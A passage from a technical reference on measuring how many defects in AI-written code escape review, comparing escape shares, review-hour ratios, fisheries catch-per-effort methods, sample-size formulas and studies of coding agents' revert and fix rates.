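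Yet reverts and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the AI-written code contained fewer defects, the company's automated reviewers caught the defects that people no longer looked for, or the extra escaped defects hadn't surfaced yet. We can't use the curve to choose between these explanations because the study measured how long pull requests took, not how long people spent reading them.

### The missing measurement

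No public dataset yet records both how long people actively read AI-written code and what share of its defects they found. Without both measurements, nobody can estimate k or u for current code or tell whether either is changing. The Cisco tool recorded hours, but not the defects that reviewers missed. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files and knew exactly how long each participant looked at them, but chose not to score how many faults people found. An experiment could produce a first estimate by giving some reviewers twice as long as others to read real AI-written code and scoring how many faults they found.

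## Whether human review time belongs in the denominator

The share of defects that escape can stay the same while human review time doubles. On the detection curve from the previous section, a team whose reviewers find defects half as fast (k halves) must read for 8 hours per thousand lines instead of 4 to keep missing 18% of the defects. The escape share alone would not show the extra hours, and the team may not be able to double them again.

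*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives some reason to expect this pattern. It uses a similar curve to model a person checking an AI's drafts. In one example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but 600 minutes are lost if it gets through. The person picks the checking time that minimizes the expected total time spent and lost. By Lijo's formula, that is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain a defect and about 16 minutes if 20% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect, so the longer checking time is the only sign that the AI has become twice as error-prone. The escape share would even halve, because the same number of defects get through out of twice as many.

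The model assumes that people know how often the AI is wrong, which may be optimistic. The model is still a good argument for recording review hours, but deciding where to put them in the measure is harder.

### Escapes per review hour

The obvious way to include review time is to divide the number of escaped defects by the hours people spent on review. The table shows this ratio for four invented cases, each with the same amount of code.

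| | Escapes | Review hours | Escapes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Hours double, escapes stay the same | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Hours fall to a quarter, escapes halve | 50 | 250 | 0.20 |
| No human review | 50 | 0 | undefined |

If a team doubles its review time from 1,000 to 2,000 hours and just as many defects escape, the ratio halves, as if review had improved. If review time instead falls to 250 hours and half as many defects escape, the ratio doubles, even though the team has fewer escapes for a quarter of the work. Without human review, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. This is a serious problem because some teams already let automated systems approve low-risk changes.

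A sensible measure should get worse if a team spends more hours on review without reducing escaped defects, but dividing escapes by hours makes it improve. Multiplying escapes by hours would avoid this, though a team that never reviewed any code would then get a perfect score of zero.

The ratio also misleads when the extra hours do catch defects. Suppose 100,000 lines contain 1,000 defects, and no amount of reading would reveal 5% of them (u = 5%, with k = 0.5 as before). Reviewers who spend 2 hours per thousand lines miss about 400 defects in 200 hours, or 2.0 per hour. If they spend 8 hours per thousand lines, they miss about 67 in 800 hours, or 0.08 per hour. Escapes fall by a factor of 6 but the ratio falls by a factor of 24, although the code and the reviewers' skill are the same.

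A team whose hours never change could use the ratio safely, but the number of escapes alone would tell it just as much.

Lijo compares work done with and without AI, and reports the time saved separately from the change in how often defects escape. On these measures, the doubled hours in the table are a clear loss, since the team spent more time and released just as many defects, and the cut to 250 hours is a clear gain. The team needs to estimate how long an escaped defect takes to deal with only when one measure improves and the other worsens. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if those defects take less than 600 minutes each, on average, to deal with later.

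Reporting both review hours and escaped defects is a good habit, but it doesn't explain why the numbers changed. If hours fall and escaped defects rise, the code may have become harder to review, or people may have read less of it.

### Defects caught per hour

Teams more often divide the defects they catch by the hours they spend on review. This ratio is useful for deciding what to review next. If reviewers are finding three defects an hour in the payments code and one a day in an internal report generator, they should probably keep reading the payments code.

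As a measure of quality, though, defects caught per review hour can rise either because reviewers get better or because the code gets worse. Suppose code has 10 defects per thousand lines and people spend 2 hours reading each thousand lines, with the same u and k. They catch 3.0 defects an hour. The two invented cases below both raise that figure to 4.1.

| | Caught per hour | Escapes per thousand lines |
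|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Reviewers find defects twice as fast | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| The defect rate rises from 10 to 13.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

The catch rate is the same in the last two rows, but the number of hidden defects has more than halved in one and risen by over a third in the other.

The definition of a defect matters just as much. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, examined 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of them didn't affect the software's visible functions and only made the code harder to understand or change. Most of these wouldn't count as defects under this report's definition. A team that logged both kinds would report roughly four times the catch rate of a team that logged only functional faults, even if their reviews were identical. Mäntylä and Lassenius conclude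 that industrial reports giving only the number of defects per person-hour "have little value".

### Catch per unit effort

Fisheries scientists have worked on the same problem for decades. They can't count the fish in the sea, so they often have to estimate numbers from what fishing boats catch. Maunder and Punt (2004), in *Standardizing catch and effort data*, review the methods, which start from a simple equation:

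catch = catchability × effort × abundance

Catchability is the fraction of the fish that one unit of effort removes. Dividing both sides by effort gives

catch per unit of effort = catchability × abundance

The catch rate therefore tracks the number of fish only if catchability stays constant. In code review, the catch is the number of defects found, the effort is the hours spent reading, and the abundance is the number of defects present. Catchability corresponds to k in the detection curve.

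In an example from Maunder and Punt, two fishers work the same waters, where the number of fish stays constant. One catches fish twice as fast as the other, but over ten years the faster fisher's share of the total effort falls from 80% to 20%. The table uses this reference's own figures of 100 fishing days a year and daily catches of 2 fish for the faster fisher and 1 for the slower.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
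|---|---|---|
| Faster fisher's catch | 80 days × 2 = 160 | 20 days × 2 = 40 |
| Slower fisher's catch | 20 days × 1 = 20 | 80 days × 1 = 80 |
| Total catch per day | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The overall catch rate drops by a third, and a careless analyst would conclude that a third of the fish had gone.

A team that moves its reviewing from people to AI could make the same mistake. Even if the code stays the same, it will seem to have improved if the AI reviewer finds fewer defects per unit of effort than the people it replaces, because the overall catch rate will fall. If the AI finds more, the code will seem to have got worse.

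Catchability can also depend on how many fish there are. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared 297 series of catch rates with independent estimates from research surveys. They fitted a power curve:

catch per unit of effort = constant × abundance^β

If β were 1, the catch rate would fall in proportion to the stock. Harley and colleagues found an average β between 0.64 and 0.75 for the three groups of fish they examined, so catch rates tended to stay high while fish became scarce. With a β of 0.7, a stock could lose 90% of its fish while the catch rate fell by only 80%. Harley and colleagues add that their estimates of β are probably about 10% too high, which would mean that catch rates understate the decline slightly more.

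*Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment*, by Hoyle, Campbell and colleagues, describes how this can happen. A shrinking population may retreat to its best habitat, where boats still find fish at the same density. Crews may also spend more of each day searching, which can hide a decline if analysts count effort in days.

Reviewers who know the code go first to the files where they expect trouble, so they too may find defects at a fairly steady rate even when the total number changes a lot. If their β were 0.7, doubling the number of defects would raise their catch rate by only 62%. This is speculative, because β for code reviewers is unknown.

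Hoyle and colleagues also warn of "effort creep", the tendency for a day's fishing to yield a larger catch over the years as crews learn and their equipment improves. Review hours have the same weakness as a unit. A reviewer may find more in an hour with an AI tool that summarises the change and runs the code on request than in an hour without one.

### Put effort in the model, not under the count

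The older remedy in fisheries is to convert all effort into standard vessel days. In the example with two fishers, a day by the slower one counts as half a standard day. Year 1 then has 80 + 10 = 90 standard days, and Year 10 has 20 + 40 = 60. The catch per standard day is 180/90 = 2.0 in Year 1 and 120/60 = 2.0 in Year 10, which correctly shows no change.

This method needs a vessel that fishes for many years without changing much. The closest equivalent in code review is an AI reviewer that is kept unchanged, though its results can only represent the kinds of defects it can find.

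Most analysts now use statistical models instead. For counts of fish, Maunder and Punt recommend predicting the catch itself and including effort as an input to the model. Analysts can enter effort as an offset, which normally assumes that twice the effort brings twice the catch, or as an ordinary explanatory variable, whose effect is estimated from the data. An offset wouldn't help much with code review because it makes the same assumption as the ratio, and reviewers find fewer defects per hour the longer they read.

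To turn the model into an index, analysts use it to predict each year's catch while holding constant the variables that affect catchability. These predictions estimate what the boats would have caught if they had fished the same way every year.

A software team could do this with planted defects or with defects from an audit. The model would use the hours of reading, the reviewer, the type of defect, the AI checks that ran, and the year the author wrote the code to predict whether each defect escapes. The team could then estimate what share of defects would have escaped each year if the review had been the same every year. Maunder and Punt note that one model can include several measures of effort, so human hours and AI spending don't need to share a unit.

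The method can go wrong if the team adjusts for too much. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of warming water that reduces the number of young fish. If analysts assume that temperature only affects how easy fish are to catch, and hold it constant, they remove a real decline from their estimate. Similarly, if AI systems write more complex code, a team that holds complexity constant may remove the change it was looking for. The team should therefore limit its adjustments to what reviewers do and let the code itself vary.

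The model also can't separate the effects of two things that always change together. If every reviewer halved their reading time in the month when the team adopted AI coding, no statistical method could distinguish which change let more defects through. The team would need some code from both periods that people had read for similar lengths of time.

### Two measures that use hours properly

The detection curve leads to two measures, both this reference's own, that could replace escapes per hour. The first is the escape share at a fixed reference effort. The team picks a number of hours per thousand lines and always asks what share of defects would escape if people read for that long:

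escape share at reference effort h₀ = u + (1 − u) × exp(−kh₀)

The team from the start of this section kept its share of missed defects at 18% only by doubling its review hours. With the reference effort set at 4 hours, that share rises from 18% to 40%, which makes the loss visible.

The second measure is the number of hours per thousand lines that people need in order to hold the escape share at a target, s. Setting the curve equal to s and solving for the hours gives

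s − u = (1 − u) × exp(−kh)

h = (1/k) × ln((1 − u) / (s − u))

With u = 5%, k = 0.5 and a target of 10%, h = 2 × ln(0.95/0.05) = 5.9 hours per thousand lines. If k halves, h doubles to 11.8. If u reaches 10%, no finite h meets the target, because defects that nobody could find by reading already account for the full 10%.

The two measures react quite differently as u approaches the target. Here k stays at 0.5.

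| Undetectable by reading (u) | Escape share at 4 hours | Hours needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 5.9 |
| 7% | 20% | 6.9 |
| 9% | 21% | 9.0 |
| 9.9% | 22% | 13.6 |
| 10% | 22% | no amount is enough |

The share at fixed effort rises slowly, by a few points. The hours needed to reach the target also rise slowly at first, then sharply just before the target becomes impossible.

A team should use the share at fixed effort to judge whether its checks are keeping up with its code, since this measure removes the effect of people reading more or less. The hours needed are useful for planning staffing. A team that writes 100,000 new lines a year and needs 5.9 hours of review per 1,000 lines needs about 590 hours in total. If it triples its output and k halves, it needs about 3,530 hours, six times as many. It can then compare that figure with the hours its reviewers have.

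The share at fixed effort is also much easier to measure. The team plants defects, stops the reviewers after 4 hours per thousand lines, and counts what they missed, without assuming any particular curve. Finding the hours needed means testing several reading times or trusting the curve, and Lijo found in simulations that a similar formula for the best checking time breaks down if detection isn't exponential. Small errors can also change the result a lot. In the previous section, changing one miss rate from 18% to 22% moved the estimate of u from 5% to 14%, which takes a 10% target from needing 5.9 hours to being out of reach.

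### Whether to count AI review time

Review effort counts only human hours, and it should stay that way because an hour of AI review isn't a stable quantity. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review the same 90 AI-written patches at low, medium and high effort settings. The researchers' final labels classed 55 of the patches as wrong, even though they had passed a benchmark's tests. Opus 5.5, the most expensive model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, accepted 78% and 51%.

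Money is no better as a common unit. A review by Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as one by Opus at medium, and the study couldn't settle which was more accurate. (The error rates may also be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Shen and colleagues think the original request may not have required what the failing test checked.)

An AI reviewer's effort can also depend on the error rate people tell it to expect. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The model and briefs stayed the same while the instructions changed. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they put the rate at 3%, the reviewer checked about 7 fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

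Teams should therefore treat AI review as one of the available checks, and state the model, the effort setting, the instructions and the price limit. They should report its cost in money in a separate column, as Lijo also recommends. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studies this cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process during a review, and notes that earlier work measured only the human attention, time or effort that review takes.

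AI review still affects the result, because it changes how many defects are left for people to find. If the automatic checks leave a share a of all defects, the formula becomes

h = (1/k) × ln((a − u) / (s − u))

With u = 5%, k = 0.5 and a target of 10%, people need to spend 3.9 hours reviewing each thousand lines if the automatic checks leave 40% of the defects. If a better AI reviewer cuts that to 20%, people need 2.2 hours, and at 10% they don't need to read the code. These figures are probably too low, since k would fall as the easy defects disappear.

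Time that people spend on an AI reviewer's comments counts as review effort, including time spent dismissing false alarms. AI review might not save as much human time as teams hope. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of developers, tested whether using AI for review was associated with less difficulty handling the volume of reviews. Its results don't support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. One participant described realising that they could spend eight hours a day just on reviews. Teams also have to exclude machine comments from their records of human effort because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, bots can make people seem to review more than they do.

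*The End of Code Review* goes much further, arguing that AI agents already leave so few defects for people to find that human review is no longer worthwhile. A team can test this claim on its own code by measuring the share of defects that escape with the reference effort set to zero and then to 4 hours. If 40% escape with no human review and 10% with 4 hours, people are still catching 30% of all defects. If the figures are 10% and 9%, the paper is probably right about that team. Escapes per hour can't be used for this test because it is undefined when review time is zero.

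### A company that set out to double its output

A study by He and colleagues looked at a company whose chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The case shows how much depends on review hours that nobody recorded. The table compares the period before the target, mostly early 2025, with spring 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
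| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share of pull requests that undo earlier ones | | flat or slightly lower |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller percentage of the total. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. By this reference's own arithmetic, people reviewed about 89 of the first 100 and commented on 39, then reviewed about 211 of the 310 and commented on 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

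If each kind of review took as long as it used to, total reading time rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.4. The increase was about 1.7 times if silent approvals took no time, since total hours then rose with the number of commented reviews, and about 2.4 times if silent approvals took as long as commented reviews.

Over the same period, the amount of code grew faster. Lines changed per developer rose 2.4-fold while pull requests per developer doubled, so the company's total lines changed probably rose about 3.6-fold. On these assumptions, review time per thousand lines fell by between a third and a half. If reviewers had started at 4 hours per thousand lines, with u = 5% and k = 0.5, the share of defects that human reviewers missed would have risen from 18% to between 31% and 43%. Those starting values are invented, and the estimate leaves out any defects the AI reviewers caught.

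Here is what each measure would show, using reverts as a stand-in for escapes.

| Measure | Result | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped density | Flat or slightly down | Escapes that nobody noticed or that people fixed without a revert |
| Escape share | No answer | The number of defects introduced |
| Escapes per review hour | Up by 1.3 to 1.9 times | Actual reading time |
| Defects caught per hour | No answer | Defects caught, and actual reading time |
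| Escape share at fixed effort | No answer | The share missed at any known reading time |
| Hours needed for a fixed share | No answer | Both k and u |

Escapes per hour rises in this table only because reverts roughly tripled along with output while review hours grew more slowly. The increase would look like a serious decline in quality, although the share of pull requests reverted didn't increase. If reviewers had quadrupled their hours, the same number of reverts would have looked like an improvement.

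The flat reverts are encouraging, but we can't tell from any of these measures which explanation in the previous section is right: better code, effective AI reviewers, or escaped defects that haven't surfaced yet. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

However, the researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for defects in the new code or for old ones that developers finally had time to repair, and the researchers can't tell which without the company's issue tracker. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise in the records.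 In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers opened more fixes in the same repository than they did after other pull requests, but they also opened more new features, by a similar amount.

The data also can't show whether AI-written code was harder to review. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same authors. Either a fall in k or longer queues would produce that delay. An audit that spent equal effort on code merged before and after the target, with defects planted in both, could distinguish these causes.

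## Which trends would show the gap growing or shrinking

Even a team with perfect records should decide which change in which number would count as growth before it sees the results. The rule below, which is this reference's own, defines the hidden-defect gap by two numbers: the full escape share at a reference effort, and the hours of human review needed to hold that share at a target.

- The gap grows if either number rises.
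- The gap shrinks if one number falls and the other doesn't rise.

If neither number changes, the gap hasn't changed. The rule applies only when the team compares similar code, follows both periods for the same length of time, and searches equally hard for defects after release.

The two numbers usually move together, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the share of defects that no amount of reading would reveal (u) rises from 5% to 9%, while reviewers get faster at finding the rest (k rises from 0.5 to 0.7). The share that escapes after 4 hours per thousand lines falls from 18% to 15%, but the hours needed to reach a 10% share rise from 5.9 to 6.4. Under the rule, the gap has grown because the share of defects that reading can't reveal has risen. A team that never aims for 10% might care more about the drop from 18% to 15%, so it should publish both numbers.

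Neither number depends on how much code the team writes, so the team should also report total escaped defects beside the verdict to measure harm.

### Reading the share and the hours together

At first, many teams will know only the share of defects that escaped and the hours people spent on review per thousand lines. The table shows what they can conclude if they ran the same full set of automatic checks in both periods.

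| | Review effort up | Review effort flat | Review effort down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escape share up** | Growing: people read more and still missed more | Growing: the same amount of reading missed more | Ambiguous: people may only have looked less |
| **Escape share flat** | Growing: people had to read more to get the same result | No change | Shrinking: less reading was enough |
| **Escape share down** | Ambiguous: the team may have bought the fall with extra hours | Shrinking: the same amount of reading missed less | Shrinking: people read less and missed less |

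To resolve the ambiguous cases, a team can calculate how much the change in review hours alone would have affected the share of missed defects. With u = 5% and k = 0.5, cutting review from 4 hours to 3 should raise that share from 18% to 26%. If the team measures 26%, the shorter review explains the whole increase, but if it measures 35%, the gap has grown as well.

The same calculation can show that the gap has grown even though fewer defects escape. Raising review from 4 hours to 6 should cut the share that escapes to 10%. If a team measures 13%, its share has fallen, but by less than it should have with the extra hours, so its gap has grown. Because these predictions rely on the curve, it is safer to plant defects in part of the new code, have people review it for the old 4 hours, and count how many they miss.

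Some evidence suggests that less review leaves more work for later. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared how often later commits changed agents' lines and people's lines in 177 open-source projects. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the rate for agents' lines was about 6% higher relative to the rate for people's lines. But later changes include new features as well as repairs, and projects that skip review more often probably differ in other ways.

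### Safer software with a wider gap

The defect rate can move in the opposite direction from the gap. Here are two invented changes from the same starting point.

| | Start | Better author, more missed | Worse author, less missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects introduced per thousand lines | 10 | 3 | 25 |
| Escape share at reference effort | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Escapes per thousand lines | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
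| Gap | | wider | narrower |

Users would prefer the software in the middle column because it is safer, even though its gap is wider. The gap is still useful as a warning of how much a team depends on the code's author making few mistakes. If the next AI model, or an unfamiliar kind of task, brought the defect rate back to 10 per thousand lines while the checks still missed 20%, 2.0 defects per thousand lines would escape, twice as many as at the start.

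That warning would be a false alarm if the share rose only because the author stopped making easy mistakes, so the team should first recalculate the share with the old mix of defects.

### What reverts by five agents show

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of five coding agents, is a good example of equal follow-up. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each, including about 3,000 written by people.

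| Author | Merged pull requests | Share that developers reverted | Odds relative to people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

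Developers reverted Codex's code about half as often as human-written code, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Combining the agents' results would have hidden this difference.

Every pull request had the same 90 days of follow-up, so no agent looks better merely because its code is newer. That bias is a real risk in AIDev, the public dataset that Kraishan used. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined popular projects from the same dataset and required 30 days of follow-up. This requirement excluded 67 of Claude Code's 130 merged pull requests because they came too close to the end of the data and had hardly had time to fail.

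Even a 90-day window could miss up to about half of the defects that people eventually find. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites research in which people took between one day and more than 11 years to discover defects, with medians typically close to 90 days or lower.

Reverts are also a poor stand-in for escapes. Kraishan looked for commits to each pull request's most-changed file whose messages read like reverts, and notes that this misses silent rewrites. It may also count too much, since a revert in a busy file could undo somebody else's change. Perhaps that is partly why Claude Code's rate is 10.5% here, when the open-source census found that developers reverted only 1.1% of its commits. (A pull request can contain several commits, which would explain some of the difference.)

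Developers usually fix a defect without reverting the whole change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific fault in an earlier one. They labelled 50 candidate pairs by hand, had an AI model judge the other 4,716, and checked a sample of its answers. Codex had the highest rate of such fixes, at 5.5% of merged pull requests, compared with 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot. Codex also had the fewest reverts, although the agents' pull requests come from partly different months and projects.

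The overall comparison is more reliable because it compares agent and human code from the same period and within the same projects. Fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Within projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Xia and Miller found something similar in a year of data from 182 projects. Developers and agents made corrective changes to lines written by agents at a 49% higher rate than to lines written by people. For reverts alone the estimate was 42% higher, but there were too few reverts to tell whether the rates differed, and the interval ran from 43% lower to 254% higher.

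A higher rate of fixes could still mean that people looked harder for defects. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 70% of the fixes to agents' pull requests were made by the same agent that wrote the pull request, so some of them may have just completed unfinished tasks. The rate also depends on how commits are labeled as fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to another set of projects. Agents' code got 32% less corrective maintenance when keywords decided which commits were corrective, and 37% more when language models decided. Neither difference was statistically significant.

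Kraishan's comparison also draws largely on different projects for people and agents. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects that used agents, but most of the agents' came from elsewhere. When Rahman and colleagues applied Kraishan's measure of later file changes to their own data and compared code only within projects, no agent differed significantly from people. They didn't test reverts this way. People also choose which agent gets which task, so Devin may have been given harder tasks.

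### Trends that mislead

Several ordinary changes can look like a shrinking or growing gap when the checks and the code are no better or worse.

| What changed | What it looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New code has had less time to fail | Shrinking | Compare code at the same age and leave out anything too young |
| People search less after release | Shrinking | Run one fixed search on an old release and a new one |
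| Reviewers log more trivial findings | Shrinking | Recalculate with serious defects only |
| Authors submit more, smaller changes | Shrinking | Count reverts per thousand lines, for similar types of change |
| A new tool exposes old defects | Growing | Date each defect by when it entered the code |
| Authors make fewer easy mistakes | Growing | Apply this year's escape share for each type of defect to last year's mix |

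*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports that the share of agents' pull requests that later needed a bug fix fell over the four stages of development, most sharply between the second and third. This trend needs the first test. The agents may have improved, but people had probably also had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests. *IRJIT* (2022) cites research showing that ignoring the delay before bugs are found can also give false estimates of how well software predicts defects.

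Lengthening the follow-up window excludes newer code, which can change the result, so a longer window isn't automatically better. Rahman and colleagues first estimated that later commits changed Devin's lines at 0.90 times the rate for people's lines. When they required eight months of follow-up, 62% of Devin's lines dropped out and the estimate rose to 1.70. When they kept only that older code but limited follow-up to 150 days, the estimate was 1.72. The increase came from the choice of code, so a team that tries several windows should use the same code for all of them.

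The effort people put into finding bugs can drop suddenly. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026 because the rewards encouraged people to make up problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Fewer reports after that date would therefore be weak evidence of better code.

People may also review some agents' work less than others'. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked for visible reviewer feedback or edits in 364 merged pull requests. It found them in 29 of 49 from Copilot and 25 of 107 from Devin, but only 1 of 167 from Codex. If Codex's users also pay less attention after merging, they will find fewer reasons to revert. But some may check the work before opening the pull request, which would not show up in these counts.

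Trivial findings can distort the escape share. Suppose a team introduces 100 serious defects and misses 20. If its AI reviewer also logs 100 trivial ones, the share falls from 20% to 10%, although the same 20 defects reach users. Less serious findings can far outnumber serious ones. Stenberg reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that of the 45 reports Anthropic sent to curl, the maintainers ultimately confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be "just bugs". The other four were not bugs at all or completely wrong.

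Developers' responses to review suggestions provide an easy extra check. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) defines the adoption rate as the share of a reviewer's suggested edits that end up in the code. A falling rate suggests that more of the reviewer's findings are wrong or unimportant. A steady rate is less informative, since developers may accept trivial edits.

Splitting up changes has a similar effect on the revert rate. If a team splits each change into three pull requests, 5 reverts in 100 pull requests might become 5 in 300, so the rate drops from 5% to 1.7% even though the code is the same.

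A new search tool can make the gap appear to grow by finding old bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began searching with AI models. The bugs included one 15 years old and another 20 years old.

A new tool can also change how serious the known defects seem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the types of vulnerabilities people discover. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that those found by AI more often let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. A team that adopts an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities may think its new escapes are more dangerous than its old ones, so it should compare the severity of defects found by the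 same tool in both periods.

Some of the growth may be real, though, because every patch is new code. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggested that the rush to patch was breaking things.

### Three baselines

The natural baseline is the team's own past, since the codebase and many of the people stay the same. But a team may change its AI model, tasks and deadlines in the same year, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

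Human-written code from the same period is a useful comparison because it has the same reviewers and bug-finders. Suppose the escape share for a team's AI-written code rises from 10% to 16%, while the share for its human-written code rises from 10% to 14%. Something that affects both, such as hurried reviewers, probably accounts for about 4 points of the 6-point rise for AI-written code.

This comparison should stay within one project, because projects differ widely. In one project that Rahman and colleagues studied, later commits changed 17% of the lines written by agents under close supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the agents had written only 30 lines. Human code is also becoming a less reliable baseline. Xia and Miller warn that their human code may include AI suggestions that left no record, which would make the two groups look more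 alike than they are. As AI takes over routine work, people may also be left with the hardest tasks.

Keeping the set of checks frozen removes the effect of better tools from a trend. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a year of tests by the security firm Veracode, in which more than 100 models produced secure code in an average of 56% of tasks. The average a year earlier was 55%, according to *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026). This is evidence that the rate of security flaws on such tasks hasn't improved much, but it doesn't show whether the gap has changed, because the count includes only flaws that Veracode's tests caught. To measure the gap, a team has to use planted defects or an audit to count what its frozen checks miss.

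The decision rule should compare a team's new code with its own earlier code, using a frozen set of checks. Comparing against human-written code can then help explain the result, and an updated set of checks shows whether new tools have made up for any loss.

### How many defects a verdict needs

Small changes in the escape share are hard to distinguish from chance. A standard formula gives the number of defects needed in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from share p₁ to share p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

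defects per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rise from 10% to 12%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 defects in each period.

| Change in escape share | Defects needed per period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

At 10 defects per thousand lines, 3,800 defects means 380,000 lines of new code in each period. The formula also works only if the team knows about every defect, including those that escaped. A team could plant 200 defects a year and know exactly how many its checks missed, but with so few it could detect only a very large change in the share missed, such as a doubling from 10% to 20%.

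The formula treats defects as independent, but they rarely are. Defects in the same project share authors, reviewers and tests, so they tend to escape together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of defects per project and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 defects per project and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 3,800 to about 7,500.

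Treating lines from the same project as independent can make results look much more certain than they are. Rahman and colleagues had 644,177 lines of code, and treating each as independent made their intervals about 50 times too narrow. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so by this reference's own rough calculation, those lines held about as much information as 300 independent ones. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons of Devin's code with people's across projects suggested that Devin's needed changing sooner, but only 3 did once they accounted for the similarity of lines within a project.

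A team that finds no significant change should therefore say how large a change it could have detected. With 680 defects per period, it would probably have noticed a rise from 10% to 15% but could easily have missed a rise to 12%. If a rise to 12% would matter to its users, the team should report "can't tell" instead of using the flat row of the verdict table.

### Rare, severe defects

The defects that matter most will almost always be too rare for their counts to show a trend. If a team averages four severe escapes a year and wants to know whether a new process has cut that to two, by the same method it would need about 12 years of records before the change and 12 after. A year without severe escapes is also weak evidence of improvement, since a team that averages three a year will have none in about 5% of years.

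The team can learn more from severe defects that it caught. After one check finds such a defect, the team can run the other checks on the original code and record how many also find it. Suppose the team catches 40 severe defects each year, and the number that only one check can find rises from 4 to 16. Even if none escapes, the team now has much less protection against a lapse in any one check. This near-miss count is this reference's own suggestion. It can't include defects that every check missed, so it should supplement planted defects and audits of the most critical code.

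The team should also investigate each severe escaped defect to find out whether an available check would have caught it and whether anyone ran that check. One severe defect that gets past every available check doesn't establish a trend, but it reveals a weakness the team can work on.

Severity ratings will drift without a fixed rule. Mozilla's developers rate many bugs as high severity from predictable crash symptoms, assuming that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort, and generally don't build an attack to check. This makes the ratings quick and fairly consistent, but they may overstate the harm. Attackers usually need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection, and Mozilla saw its AI models repeatedly try one route that an earlier design change had closed. A stronger design can therefore reduce the harm from escaped defects without changing the gap.

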